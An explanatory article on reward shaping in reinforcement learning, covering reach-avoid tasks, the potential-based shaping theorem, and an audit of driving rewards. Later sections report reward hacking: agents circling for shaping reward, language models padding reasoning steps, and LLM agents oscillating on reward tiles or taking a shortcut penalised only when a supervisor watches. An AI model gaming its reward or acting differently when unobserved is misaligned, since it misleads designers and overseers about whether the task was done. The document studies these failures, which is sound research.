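# Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning: Why Hand-Designed Rewards Fail When an Agent Must Reach a Goal and Avoid Hazards

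## Rewards, costs and tasks that combine a goal with a hazard

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make decisions that maximize its total reward. The reward is a number, usually produced by a rule that a human designer writes. Reward shaping adds extra terms to that rule so that the agent learns faster. The name comes from animal training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who taught pigeons new movements by feeding them for getting closer and closer to the desired movement.

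Some of the sharpest criticism of reward shaping concerns tasks in which an agent must reach a goal without touching a hazard on the way. To follow the dispute, readers need a few terms and an example, which here is a room with a vase in it.

### States, policies and returns

A robot has to reach its charging dock, four tiles to its right. A glass vase stands in the way, two tiles to the robot's right. The robot's *state* is the tile it occupies, and its *actions* are the four moves up, down, left and right. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in a run. The straight trajectory takes four steps but breaks the vase, while a detour through the next row takes six steps and avoids it.

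Suppose the designer pays 10 for arriving at the dock and nothing for any other step. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, which comes to 10 on either route. Most designers, though, shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

At γ = 0.9, the straight run has a discounted return of 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, and the detour has 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90. Because the reward contains no term for the vase, the policy with the highest expected return runs it over.

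Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no natural end, and it sets how far ahead the agent looks (Roy, 2024, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). As a rule of thumb, the agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Designers often discount even when the task has a natural end.

Suppose the designer now subtracts a penalty c whenever the robot enters the vase's tile. The straight run enters it on the second step, which lowers its return by 0.9c, so the detour has the higher return once c exceeds about 1.54. That threshold applies only to this room and this discount factor. If a cupboard blocks the next row and the detour takes twelve steps, the threshold rises to about 4.6, and a penalty of 2, which protected the vase in the first room, is too small to protect it in the second. In the first room,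 raising γ to 0.99 lowers the threshold to about 0.2.

### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and what each number measures

A reward given only on arrival is a *sparse reward*. It is easy to specify but hard to learn from, because the agent receives no information until it reaches the dock by luck. A robot that picks among four directions at random makes the straight run one time in 256. If success required one particular sequence of twenty moves, the robot would find it about once in a trillion attempts. Real tasks often have sparse rewards. Bahrpeyma's example is a robot arm that is rewarded only after it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in the right place. The reward also doesn't identify which of the many earlier actions led to it.

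So designers add a *dense reward*, one that the agent receives at nearly every step, such as a few points for each move that brings the robot closer to the dock. Roy notes that dense rewards can make learning dramatically faster. But the agent can also learn to pursue them instead of the goal. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps. The agent earned credit for every step that looked locally correct, up to a cap on the number of steps. With γ = 1, a late reward counted as much as an early one, so the agent learned to prolong its trajectories. The researchers responded with an asymmetric return, which discounts the dense rewards but not the final reward for success.

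*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on reward functions written by language models, explains more generally that in a task that ends, a bonus given at every step can reward the agent for delaying the end. A bonus given once, at a milestone, can't accumulate like this, though it may still change which trajectory ranks highest. One mathematical form of shaping, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policies unchanged, but most hand-written rewards do not have that form.

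It helps to keep four quantities apart.

The *task metric* is the measure of success the designer cares about. In the room, it is whether the robot docked and whether the vase is unbroken. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) treats it as a score for a complete trajectory, used only to judge the result of training.

The *training reward* is the number that the learning algorithm maximises. Designers commonly build it as a weighted sum of terms, one for each event they want to encourage or discourage.

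A *shaping reward* is a part of that sum whose only purpose is to guide the agent. In Bahrpeyma's notation, the agent trains on R + F, the original reward plus the shaping term, while the designer judges it on R alone. The reward for moving closer to the dock is a shaping reward because nobody wants closeness for its own sake.

A *cost function* scores undesirable events. The designer can subtract the cost from the reward, as with the vase penalty, or keep it separate and require it to stay below a limit, as in constrained decision processes.

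The difference between a shaping reward and a cost is important but easy to miss when both are terms in one sum. Roy points out that in chess, a reward for capturing pieces is a hint about how to win. Avoiding obstacles is a requirement in its own right rather than a hint about how to reach a destination, and he calls both reaching the destination and avoiding obstacles nonnegotiable. Once the robot has learned its route, a designer could remove the reward for closeness and lose nothing, but removing the vase penalty would change the task.

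### The reach-avoid task

A *reach-avoid task* states the two requirements without weights. Let G be the target set, the states in which the agent has achieved its goal, and let B be the avoid set, the states it must not enter. The two sets have no state in common. A trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … succeeds if there is a time t such that

s_t is in G, and s_k is not in B for any k ≤ t.

The agent succeeds if it reaches the target G without first entering the forbidden region B. In the room, G is the dock and B is the vase's tile, and the detour succeeds whether it takes six steps or sixty. When chance affects the outcome, the natural score for a policy is the probability that its trajectory succeeds.

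If success means reaching the dock without breaking the vase, the designer doesn't have to decide how many steps a vase is worth. But this definition treats all failures as equally bad, whether the robot breaks the vase or never leaves its starting tile. Ranking policies by success probability alone therefore puts one that docks safely 1% of the time and breaks the vase the other 99% above one that stays put. That ranking is plainly wrong for a real hazard, so the designer still has to decide what the agent should do when no safe route exists.

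Li and Zitnik (2025), in *Prompting Decision Transformers for Zero-Shot Reach-Avoid Policies*, give three instances:

- **A robot arm near a fragile object.** The state describes the position of the arm, the target set is a point that the gripper must reach, and the avoid set is the space around the object.
- **A car among pedestrians.** The target is a destination. The pedestrians move, so the state has to include where they are, and the avoid set consists of the combinations in which car and person meet.
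- **Cell reprogramming.** Biologists try to turn one type of cell into another by intervening in its genes. The state is the cell's pattern of gene activity, the target is a therapeutic pattern, and the avoid set contains intermediate patterns that could give rise to a tumour.

The arm and the car move through physical space, where a designer can measure distance to the goal and reward progress. It is much less obvious what counts as progress in a cell, because a pattern may closely resemble the target yet have no safe path to it.

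In all three, unlike in the room, entering the avoid set can do irreversible harm, so an agent cannot always learn by trying and may have to learn from recordings instead. Li and Zitnik add that goals and hazards change after training. For example, someone rearranges the furniture around a household robot, or a new patient has different risk factors. If the hazard's size is part of the cost function, each change means writing a new cost function and training again.

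### Three charges against shaping

Li and Zitnik want methods that need no hand-designed reward or cost function. Their own method gives the policy its goal and its forbidden regions as inputs. Their one-sentence justification is that reward shaping is often brittle and needs expert knowledge of the domain, especially when preferences about reaching and avoiding are hard to encode or conflict. They use "reward shaping" loosely to mean designing rewards and costs by hand. At that point they support the sentence with four citations and no experiment, so it is best read as three claims that still need evidence.

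Brittleness means that a small change in the reward or the setting produces a large change in behaviour. In the earlier room example, a cupboard made an adequate penalty inadequate. In larger systems, according to Roy, a designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, but the agent explores a large environment and ends up in others. The effects of repairs are also hard to predict, because rewards accumulate over time, discounting alters their relative size, and the terms compete with one another.

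If designing rewards requires expertise, that weakens one of the main attractions of reinforcement learning. Roy observes that a designer needs only to be able to rate solutions, not to know the solution, which is how a program could surpass the best human Go players. Yet the threshold of 1.54 came from working out both routes across the room beforehand, which is most of the way to solving the task by hand. Without such knowledge, the designer guesses a set of weights, trains the agent until it stops improving, looks at what it does and guesses again, so each guess takes a full training run.

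The conflict between reaching a goal and avoiding hazards is the most specific criticism of shaping, and the one its defenders should worry about most. A weighted sum requires the designer to choose how much progress offsets a given harm, and an error in either direction causes problems. Suppose that even the detour passes close enough to the vase to knock it over one time in ten, on the third step, and that the robot receives the same penalty when it does. A penalty above about 73 then gives the detour a negative expected return, and the best policy is to stand still forever.

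There are also compromises that no choice of weights will select. For example, if three policies are scored out of ten on reaching the goal and on safety, one might score 10 and 0, another 0 and 10, and a compromise 4 and 4. With any weights that add up to one, the compromise gets 4 overall, while one of the extremes gets at least 5. This is why, as Roy remarks, linear weightings can recover only the convex part of the set of best compromises. Tossing a coin between the two extremes would average 5 and 5, but half the time the agent would follow the policy that scores 0 on safety.

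### The case for better rewards

The opposing view is that these complaints are about badly designed rewards, which should be replaced with better ones. *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, proposes the reward hypothesis that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward. Roy notes that whether this is exactly true depends on careful theoretical assumptions, but he considers the wide range of tasks that researchers have already expressed as rewards to be strong evidence for it.

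*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) compares reinforcement learning to a compiler that translates a reward function into behaviour, so the programmer must first write a reward that faithfully expresses the task. Accurate rewards are often easy to write in sparse form, and dense ones are harder to get right. The paper therefore advises designers to define the task first with a correct sparse reward, and only then to add potential-based guidance, which does not alter the intended behaviour. On this view, much of what critics object to in shaping comes from using one formula both to define the task and to guide learning.

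The room gives this view some support. Even with the clumsy detour, any penalty between about 1.7 and 73 makes the detour the best policy, and a competent designer should be able to choose a value in a range that wide. The reach-avoid task also has a faithful reward. The run ends as soon as the agent enters either set, the reward is 1 if it has entered the target and 0 if it has entered the avoid set, and there is no discounting. The expected return then equals the probability of success. So the strong claim, that rewards cannot express the combination of a goal and a hazard, is false.

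The weaker claim, that people seldom manage to write and train on such a reward, is harder to dismiss. The faithful reward is as sparse as possible, and it depends on leaving out the usual discount factor. At γ = 0.9, a safe route of six steps is worth 0.59, and a risky route of four steps is worth 0.73 times its chance of success. The risky route is therefore worth more if its chance of hitting the hazard is below 19 per cent. At γ = 0.99, that threshold falls to about 2 per cent. A designer who adjusts γ to make training more stable therefore also changes how much risk the agent will accept to save two steps, even though the reward stays the same.

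## A bicycle that circled its goal, and the theorem on harmless shaping

The best-known failure of a shaping reward involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep the bicycle upright, restarting it after every fall. They also trained it to ride to a particular place while balancing. The agent learned with Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that updates its estimates of future reward after every action. A rider that can barely balance has almost no chance of reaching a distant place by luck, so the researchers added a shaping reward for driving towards the goal, but no penalty for driving away.

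The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point rather than the goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes the researchers' diagnosis that their reward function rewarded the circling, which means the learning algorithm had worked as intended.

In a simpler version, an agent moves along a straight line and gets a reward of 1 for each step closer to the goal and nothing for a step away. By going back and forth, it can earn an average of 0.5 per step forever. If the goal is ten steps away, going straight there earns 10 and then the rewards stop, while going back and forth has earned 11 after 22 steps. A bicycle can't reverse, but it can ride in a circle, which earns reward on the half that heads towards the goal and loses nothing on the other half.

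A prize for reaching the goal may not fix this. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and collect 1 plus the prize, or it can turn back and keep moving back and forth. At γ = 0.99, turning back is worth 0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + …, or about 49.7, so finishing yields more only if the prize exceeds about 48.7. At γ = 0.999 the prize must exceed about 499, and without discounting no prize is large enough. The prize needed therefore depends on the discount factor, as the right size for the vase penalty did.

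### Charging for lost ground

The obvious repair is to charge the agent as much for moving away as it earns for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state. When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

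F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compares the potential to a landscape. Ignoring the discount, the agent gains reward by climbing and loses it on the way down. According to the theorem, the shaped reward R + F and the original reward R have the same optimal policies.

The proof takes only a few lines. Write out the discounted sum of the shaping rewards along any trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

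[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens with Φ(s₂), Φ(s₃) and every later state. After T steps, all that remains is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the trajectory ends in a state whose potential is zero, the first term is zero. If the trajectory never ends, the first term approaches zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return from that state by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

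Klassen gives a different proof, which compares actions instead of whole trajectories. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same number, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. The reduction is the same under every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it. This matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum. When γ = 1, the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually ends the task.

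On the straight line, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, with γ = 1. A step closer now earns 1 and a step away earns −1. The table compares three routes from distance 3 under this reward and under the earlier one, which was given only for progress.

| Distances along the route | Paid only for steps closer | Paid by change in potential |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 4 | 3 |
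| 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 5 | 3 |

Wasted steps raise the total in the middle column but not in the last one.

At γ = 0.9 the shaping rewards vary from step to step, but their discounted total is still 3. The direct route gives 1.2, then 1.1, then 1, which discounting turns into 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81. Standing still at distance 3 gives 0.3 a step, because 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3, and an agent that stands there forever also receives a discounted total of 3. Shaping therefore adds the same amount whether the agent arrives or stays put, so the original reward determines which is better.

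Ng and colleagues also showed that the potential form is necessary in a limited sense. Without further assumptions about the task, any other shaping reward may produce suboptimal policies. Other shaping rewards can still be harmless on some tasks. On the straight line, for example, rewarding only steps closer to the goal does no harm if γ is 0.99 and the reward for arriving is 60. But the designer has to calculate the threshold to know that, whereas the potential form needs no such calculation. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

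### What the theorem leaves to the designer

The proof requires the potential to be zero wherever a run ends, which a designer can easily overlook. Suppose that, in the room with the vase, breaking the vase now ends the run. The designer uses the faithful reward for a reach-avoid task, 1 for docking and 0 for breaking the vase, with γ = 0.9. To keep the numbers positive, the designer sets the potential to 10 minus the distance to the dock. The potential is then 6 at the robot's starting point, at distance 4, and 8 at the vase, at distance 2.

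If the robot drives into the vase on its second step, its shaping rewards add up to 0.9² × 8 − 6 = 0.48. If it takes the safe six-step detour, they add up to 0.9⁶ × 10 − 6, or about −0.69, and the discounted reward for docking adds only 0.59. Breaking the vase therefore scores higher than docking safely, 0.48 compared with about −0.10. Setting the potential to zero at both endings fixes the ranking, because breaking the vase then scores −6 and docking safely scores about −5.4.

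The designer also has to find a useful potential. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the best return the agent can expect from each state. With that potential, the optimal value of every state in the shaped task is zero and learning is easy, but a designer who knows the optimal value function has already solved the task.

Ng and colleagues used rough estimates in their experiments. In one grid world, a move went in the chosen direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise, and each step gave a reward of −1. They estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. For this version, they combined the number of flags already collected with a guess at the number of steps in a direct trip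 to the goal. These estimates are sensible, but making them requires knowing the map, the error rate and the right order of the flags.

Wiewiora shows that using a poor estimate as Φ affects learning in the same way as starting with poor Q-values. Many learning algorithms store a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the future reward from taking that action. Wiewiora compared an agent that receives potential-based rewards with one that doesn't but has Φ(s) added to each of its initial Q-values. When the first agent moves from s to s′, the shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its correction. The second agent's correction includes the same two terms because Φ is already in its initial Q-values. Given the same experiences, the two agents make identical corrections throughout training. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their rule for choosing depends only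 on the differences between Q-values in a state, as almost all common rules do.

So potential-based shaping amounts to giving the agent initial value estimates. The proof is for Q-learning, which stores these estimates in a table, but Wiewiora notes that the result extends to Sarsa, the family of algorithms that Randløv and Alstrøm used. In an environment without chance, an agent with optimistic estimates finds the goal in a time that grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, while estimates that are too low may make that time grow exponentially. A bad potential can therefore keep the agent from finding the best policy in a reasonable time, even though it doesn't change which policy is best. For small tasks, Wiewiora advises skipping the shaping reward and setting the initial values directly.

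A more serious limit for tasks with hazards is that potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of policies even when that ranking is bad. In the first version of the room, where the reward ignored the vase, the straight run already outranked the detour. Using minus the distance to the goal as the potential adds exactly 4 to the total reward of each, so the straight run still ranks higher, and the robot learns more quickly to run over the vase.

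Putting the vase into the potential instead does not create a lasting penalty. Suppose the vase's tile has a potential of −100 and every other tile has 0. Entering the tile on the second step then gives a shaping reward of −90, or −81 after discounting. Leaving it on the third step gives +100, or +81 after discounting, so the two rewards cancel even though the vase is broken. Any lasting penalty for the vase has to go into the original reward, where the designer again has to choose its size.

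### Potentials that change during training

The ideal potential is unknown at the start, so one option is to learn a potential during training. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, a 2002 conference paper, tried this on a simulated two-legged walker. It derived the shaping function from the agent's first experiences and compared it with fixed shaping and with no shaping.

The theorem covers only a potential that stays fixed. The shaping terms cancel only if the agent loses on leaving a state exactly what it gained on arriving. If the potential of a state drops from 5 to 3 while the agent is there, then without discounting the agent gains 5, loses 3 and keeps 2 in extra reward. The designer can prevent this by subtracting the old value when the agent leaves, but modern training systems make this harder. Many keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the algorithm reuses, and the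 rewards in it may come from a potential that has since changed.

Bahrpeyma compares twelve families of methods that adapt the reward during training, including some that learn from human feedback and some that rely on large pretrained models. Some of the twelve replace the reward instead of adding to it, so the theorem on added rewards does not apply. Even for the rest, no one yet knows how fast the shaping can change before it makes learning unstable.

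### The same fault in later systems

OpenAI's *faulty reward functions*, a blog post from 2016, describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The boat circled, collecting power-ups, instead of following the course. The points along the way had the same effect as the rewards for the bicycle's progress, although nobody had added a shaping reward. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, since most people would try to finish the race, and thought that even a little human feedback might have prevented the circling.

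In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how an agent's capability affects its behaviour under deliberately flawed rewards. Across four environments, they varied model size, training length, the precision of the agent's actions and the noise in its observations. More capable agents often scored higher on the training reward and lower on the true one. In some cases the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability, and the true reward fell sharply. A reward that seems safe with a small agent may therefore fail with a larger one. The flaws they studied were not all shaping terms, so the result is about flawed rewards in general.

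Language models have failed in almost the same way as the bicycle. When a model learns to solve mathematical problems, the natural reward is sparse because it depends only on whether the final answer is right. A process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution up to a maximum of 1, supplies a denser reward. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added these scores to the reward for a correct answer and found that the model learned to write more and more steps.

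In one example, the problem asks for the tenth term of a sequence. The solution begins with five very short steps, such as "Understand pattern", which the reward model scores between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps consist of a single word or an emoji and score only 0.12 to 0.20. Because these scores are still above zero, every extra step adds to the solution's return, which reached 146.

Gao and colleagues tested two fixes. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so steps that score below the threshold get a negative reward and the rest get zero. Delta gives each step a reward equal to its own score minus the next step's score. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of difficult math problems, for a small model with 1.5 billion parameters.

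| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.90 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 |
| Correct answer plus step scores | 11.16 |
| With clipped step scores | 30.30 |
| With Delta | 30.68 |
| With clipping and Delta | 31.44 |

The 11.16 figure comes from the first pass through the training data because performance got much worse later. Adding the raw step scores left the model less accurate than it was before any reinforcement learning.

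Like potential-based shaping, Delta works because the differences cancel along the solution, leaving only the score of the first step. It is not quite harmless in the theorem's sense, since the model writes that first step and can influence its score. But the model can gain at most 1 point this way, compared with 5 for a correct answer. A constant penalty for every step, a more obvious fix, did not work reliably. With that penalty, a solution artificially padded with repetition could still rank above the correct one.

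Once padding no longer increased the reward, the step scores improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over rewarding correct answers alone. Gao and colleagues found gains across nearly all the models and measures they tried, so the benefit is probably real. But it is small compared with the damage the raw scores did.

The same problem has since appeared in language models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites several studies in which trained models added correct but unnecessary steps, or wrote extremely few, without becoming more accurate. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists meaningless repetition and overly short reasoning among the common forms of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. Both faults could come from adding up the rewards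 for each step. If the average step adds to the total, the model gains by writing more steps, and if it subtracts, the model gains by stopping early.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, reproduced the fault in very small environments. They gave language models text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test environments from 2017 in which the agent's reward can differ from a hidden score that measures what the designer wants. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track, and it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, repeatedly stepped onto an arrow tile and back. It wrote in its reasoning that it had been oscillating, but it carried on. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, also from 2025, completed laps and got a hidden score of 48, compared with 13 for GPT-5-mini.

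These models had not been trained on the task, and the prompt did not describe it, so it is debatable whether they were exploiting the reward or just guessing wrong. Çağatan and Zhao checked by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a related model, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, so the missing instruction explains much of the failure, but not all of it.

The training experiments are better evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. Before training, the models scored poorly on both the observed reward and the hidden score, with no such gap between the two. After training, all four stepped back and forth on an arrow tile. The two largest earned about 22 points of observed reward and a hidden score near zero, although the 14-billion-parameter run stopped before it had fully converged.

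Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, in which the models find an easy source of reward at once and never try a full lap. Their Boat Race results suggest another explanation. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, earned only 24 points of observed reward, barely more than the trained models got by going back and forth. The model had a nearly perfect hidden score, yet it earned only about half of the estimated maximum of about 50. If laps earn hardly more reward than going back and forth, better exploration would give the models little reason to switch, and the reward itself needs fixing.

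Their case for an exploration problem is stronger in another environment, where a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Neither credit for individual steps nor a longer memory of past moves stopped the models from taking the shortcut, and a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed it. A bonus for more random output changed nothing, and at ten times the strength it made the output incoherent.

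Island Navigation, also in the set, is a reach-avoid task in which the agent must cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water. The agent loses 1 point per step, and the run ends when it reaches the goal or the water. The three smaller models learned to head for the water. Çağatan and Zhao think the models mistook it for the goal, and that training reinforced the mistake because an agent that drowned quickly lost fewer points than one that wandered for a long time. In one run, the 14-billion-parameter model did learn to reach the goal, but in its other runs it did not do so reliably.

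## Driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Rewards for self-driving cars have contained a mistake much like the one in Island Navigation, where an agent lost less reward by drowning quickly than by wandering. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, audited the rewards in 19 publications on learned driving. Most of the rewards they could score gave a higher return to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that never leaves its parking space. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the audit in 2023.

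Driving is a reach-avoid task, but people also care about time, fuel, traffic law, comfort and everyone outside the car. The designer has to combine all of these into a single reward. Most feedback on a trip comes at its end, which tempts designers to add shaping rewards.

### How the audit worked

Knox and colleagues gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the top conferences and journals in robotics and machine learning, and some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They picked ten for close study, a choice they call arbitrary. For each, they tried to establish the exact reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the events that end a run. Only one paper contained all of these details, so they wrote to the other nine papers' authors.

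They judged the rewards without training any agents. A reward assigns a return to any trip one can describe, so it also ranks trips, and anyone can compare that ranking with their own. The audit turns this idea into eight sanity checks, each of which looks for one kind of problem:

1. Unsafe shaping: the reward pays for a way of driving rather than for results, and nobody has shown that this is harmless.
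2. Mismatched preferences: people agree that one trip is better than another, but the reward ranks them the other way round.
3. Wrong risk tolerance: the reward makes a gamble worthwhile at odds that people would refuse.
4. Learnable loopholes: trained agents keep doing something undesirable because it raises their return.
5. Missing attributes: the reward has no term for a result that matters, such as the passengers' comfort.
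6. Redundant attributes: two terms count the same result, as when a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both charge for one dented door.
7. Trial-and-error design: the designers adjusted the reward until their agent behaved well.
8. Incomplete description: the paper omits part of the reward or of the task.

Knox and colleagues treat unsafe shaping, mismatched preferences, wrong risk tolerance and loopholes as faults in the reward, and the other four as reasons to examine it more closely.

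All eight teams that answered questions about their reward design had tuned a weighted sum of terms by trial and error. A reward tuned this way may suit one algorithm and training set-up but work badly with others, a risk that later experiments tested directly. Trial and error may also explain why the audit found no car that circled like the bicycle, because a designer who saw that behaviour would have changed the weights before publishing.

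### Shaping in 13 of the 19 papers

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 rewards contained shaping. Another two arguably did, and four did not. The count takes some judgement, because the papers rarely separate what the designers wanted from what they thought would help the agent learn.

The shaped rewards rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles or keeping their distance, and penalized them for changing lanes or turning the wheel. This is usually good driving advice, but there are exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

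Knox and colleagues don't object to including fuel use in the reward, although it can conflict with safety, since avoiding a collision sometimes means accelerating. People care about saving fuel, as they cared about the broken vase, so with the right weight, the agent can trade fuel against safety in a way that somebody wants. But an agent that gives up safety to stay closer to the centre line gains nothing that anyone values.

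Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping. None kept the shaping separate from the rest of the reward or discussed whether it preserved the best policies, as potential-based shaping does. Two acknowledged using shaping, and only one of them, on a racing game, discussed the harm. Its cars did not take the best line around the track because they were rewarded for staying in the middle.

Only three of the eight reported their agents' returns. Without these figures, readers can't easily tell whether an agent that crashes a lot has failed to maximise its reward or has maximised a bad one.

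### Crashing halfway compared with not setting out

Knox and colleagues compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. They presume that any sensible group of people would prefer the parked car.

Of the ten rewards, seven rank a crash above staying parked and two do not. The comparison does not apply to the tenth, because collisions appear to be impossible in its task. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, illustrate the mistake with a simple example. A car that earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and then loses 1 for crashing finishes with 3, while a parked car finishes with 0.

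The table gives the estimated returns under all nine rewards. CARLA, which appears in five of the rows, is an open-source driving simulator.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, the simulator's original benchmark | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CARLA, a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA, learning that starts from imitation | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
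| CARLA, a learned planner with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| CARLA, driving from camera images | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Overtaking on a highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Turning at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Under the roundabout reward, a car moving at 5 metres per second earns about 5 points every tenth of a second, and a crash deducts 10 points. The penalty therefore cancels out only about a fifth of a second of driving at that speed.

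These returns are estimates, because Knox and colleagues often had to assume the speed and the length of the trip, usually 1 km. But the smallest of the seven margins in favour of the crash is 501 points, under a reward that subtracts about 2 points for the crash, so different assumptions would be unlikely to reverse it. Knox and colleagues also added up the rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted during training. Discounting would not reverse the ranking, because it shrinks a penalty at the end of a drive more than it shrinks the rewards for progress before it.

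It is fairer to object to including the racing game, since a video game doesn't have to meet the safety standards of a public road. Without it, six of the remaining eight still rank a crash above staying parked.

All seven rewards that rank a crash above staying parked contain shaping, and the two that rank parking higher are the only two of the ten without it. Terms for lane position are a less likely cause than rewards that accumulate at every step for speed, distance or keeping clear of other cars, because the agent is penalized for a crash only once. The intersection reward gives no positive reward per step. It subtracts 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting through.

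### The indifference point

A reward can rank a completed trip above parking, and parking above a crash, and still favour an unsafe car. In Knox's slides, a completed trip is worth 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. A car that completes 90 per cent of its trips and crashes on the rest has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. That is higher than the parked car's return of 0, though few people would want to ride in a car that crashes on one trip in ten.

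The *indifference point* makes this risk tolerance explicit. It is the probability of success p at which driving and parking have the same expected return, where G stands for the return of a trip:

G(parked) = p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(completed) − G(crash)]

With the numbers from the slides, p is 50/60, or about 0.83, so driving scores higher than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six.

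A crash rate per trip is hard to compare with human driving, so Knox and colleagues convert it to a distance. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) completed trips for each crash, and the trip that ends in the crash covers half the route. If the route is L kilometres long, the car travels

[p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × L

kilometres per crash.

Suppose completing a 10 km trip is worth 100 points, spread evenly along the route, and parking is worth 0. A crash halfway is worth 50 − C, which is 50 points for the distance covered minus a penalty C. If C is 60, the crash is worth −10, and driving breaks even with parking when the probability p of completing the trip is 10/110, or 1/11. At that rate, the car completes one trip for every ten crashes and averages 6 km per crash. Under this reward, a car that crashes every 7 km on average therefore scores higher by driving than by staying parked.

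Substituting the odds p/(1 − p) = (C − 50)/100 into the formula gives C/10 kilometres per crash. The car earns 10 points per kilometre, so a crash cancels the points from C/10 kilometres of driving.

| Penalty C | Return of a crash halfway | Kilometres per crash at which driving and parking tie |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | none: even a certain crash halfway beats parking |
| 60 | −10 | 6 |
| 20,000 | −19,950 | 2,000 |
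| 10,000,000 | −9,999,950 | 1,000,000 |

To require an average of at least a million kilometres per crash, the designer must make the crash penalty 100,000 times as large as the reward for a whole trip. Hardly anyone would arrive at that number by adjusting weights until a trained car seemed to drive sensibly.

The two rewards that ranked parking above crashing fare badly on this measure as well. For the intersection, p is about 0.83 and the route is only 20 metres long, which gives 0.11 km per crash. For driving through a crowd, p is about 0.96 on a 40-metre route, or 1.02 km per crash. (The audit prints −515.71 as the crash return in the crowd task, but the reward's formula gives about −2,342, and only that value produces the published p.)

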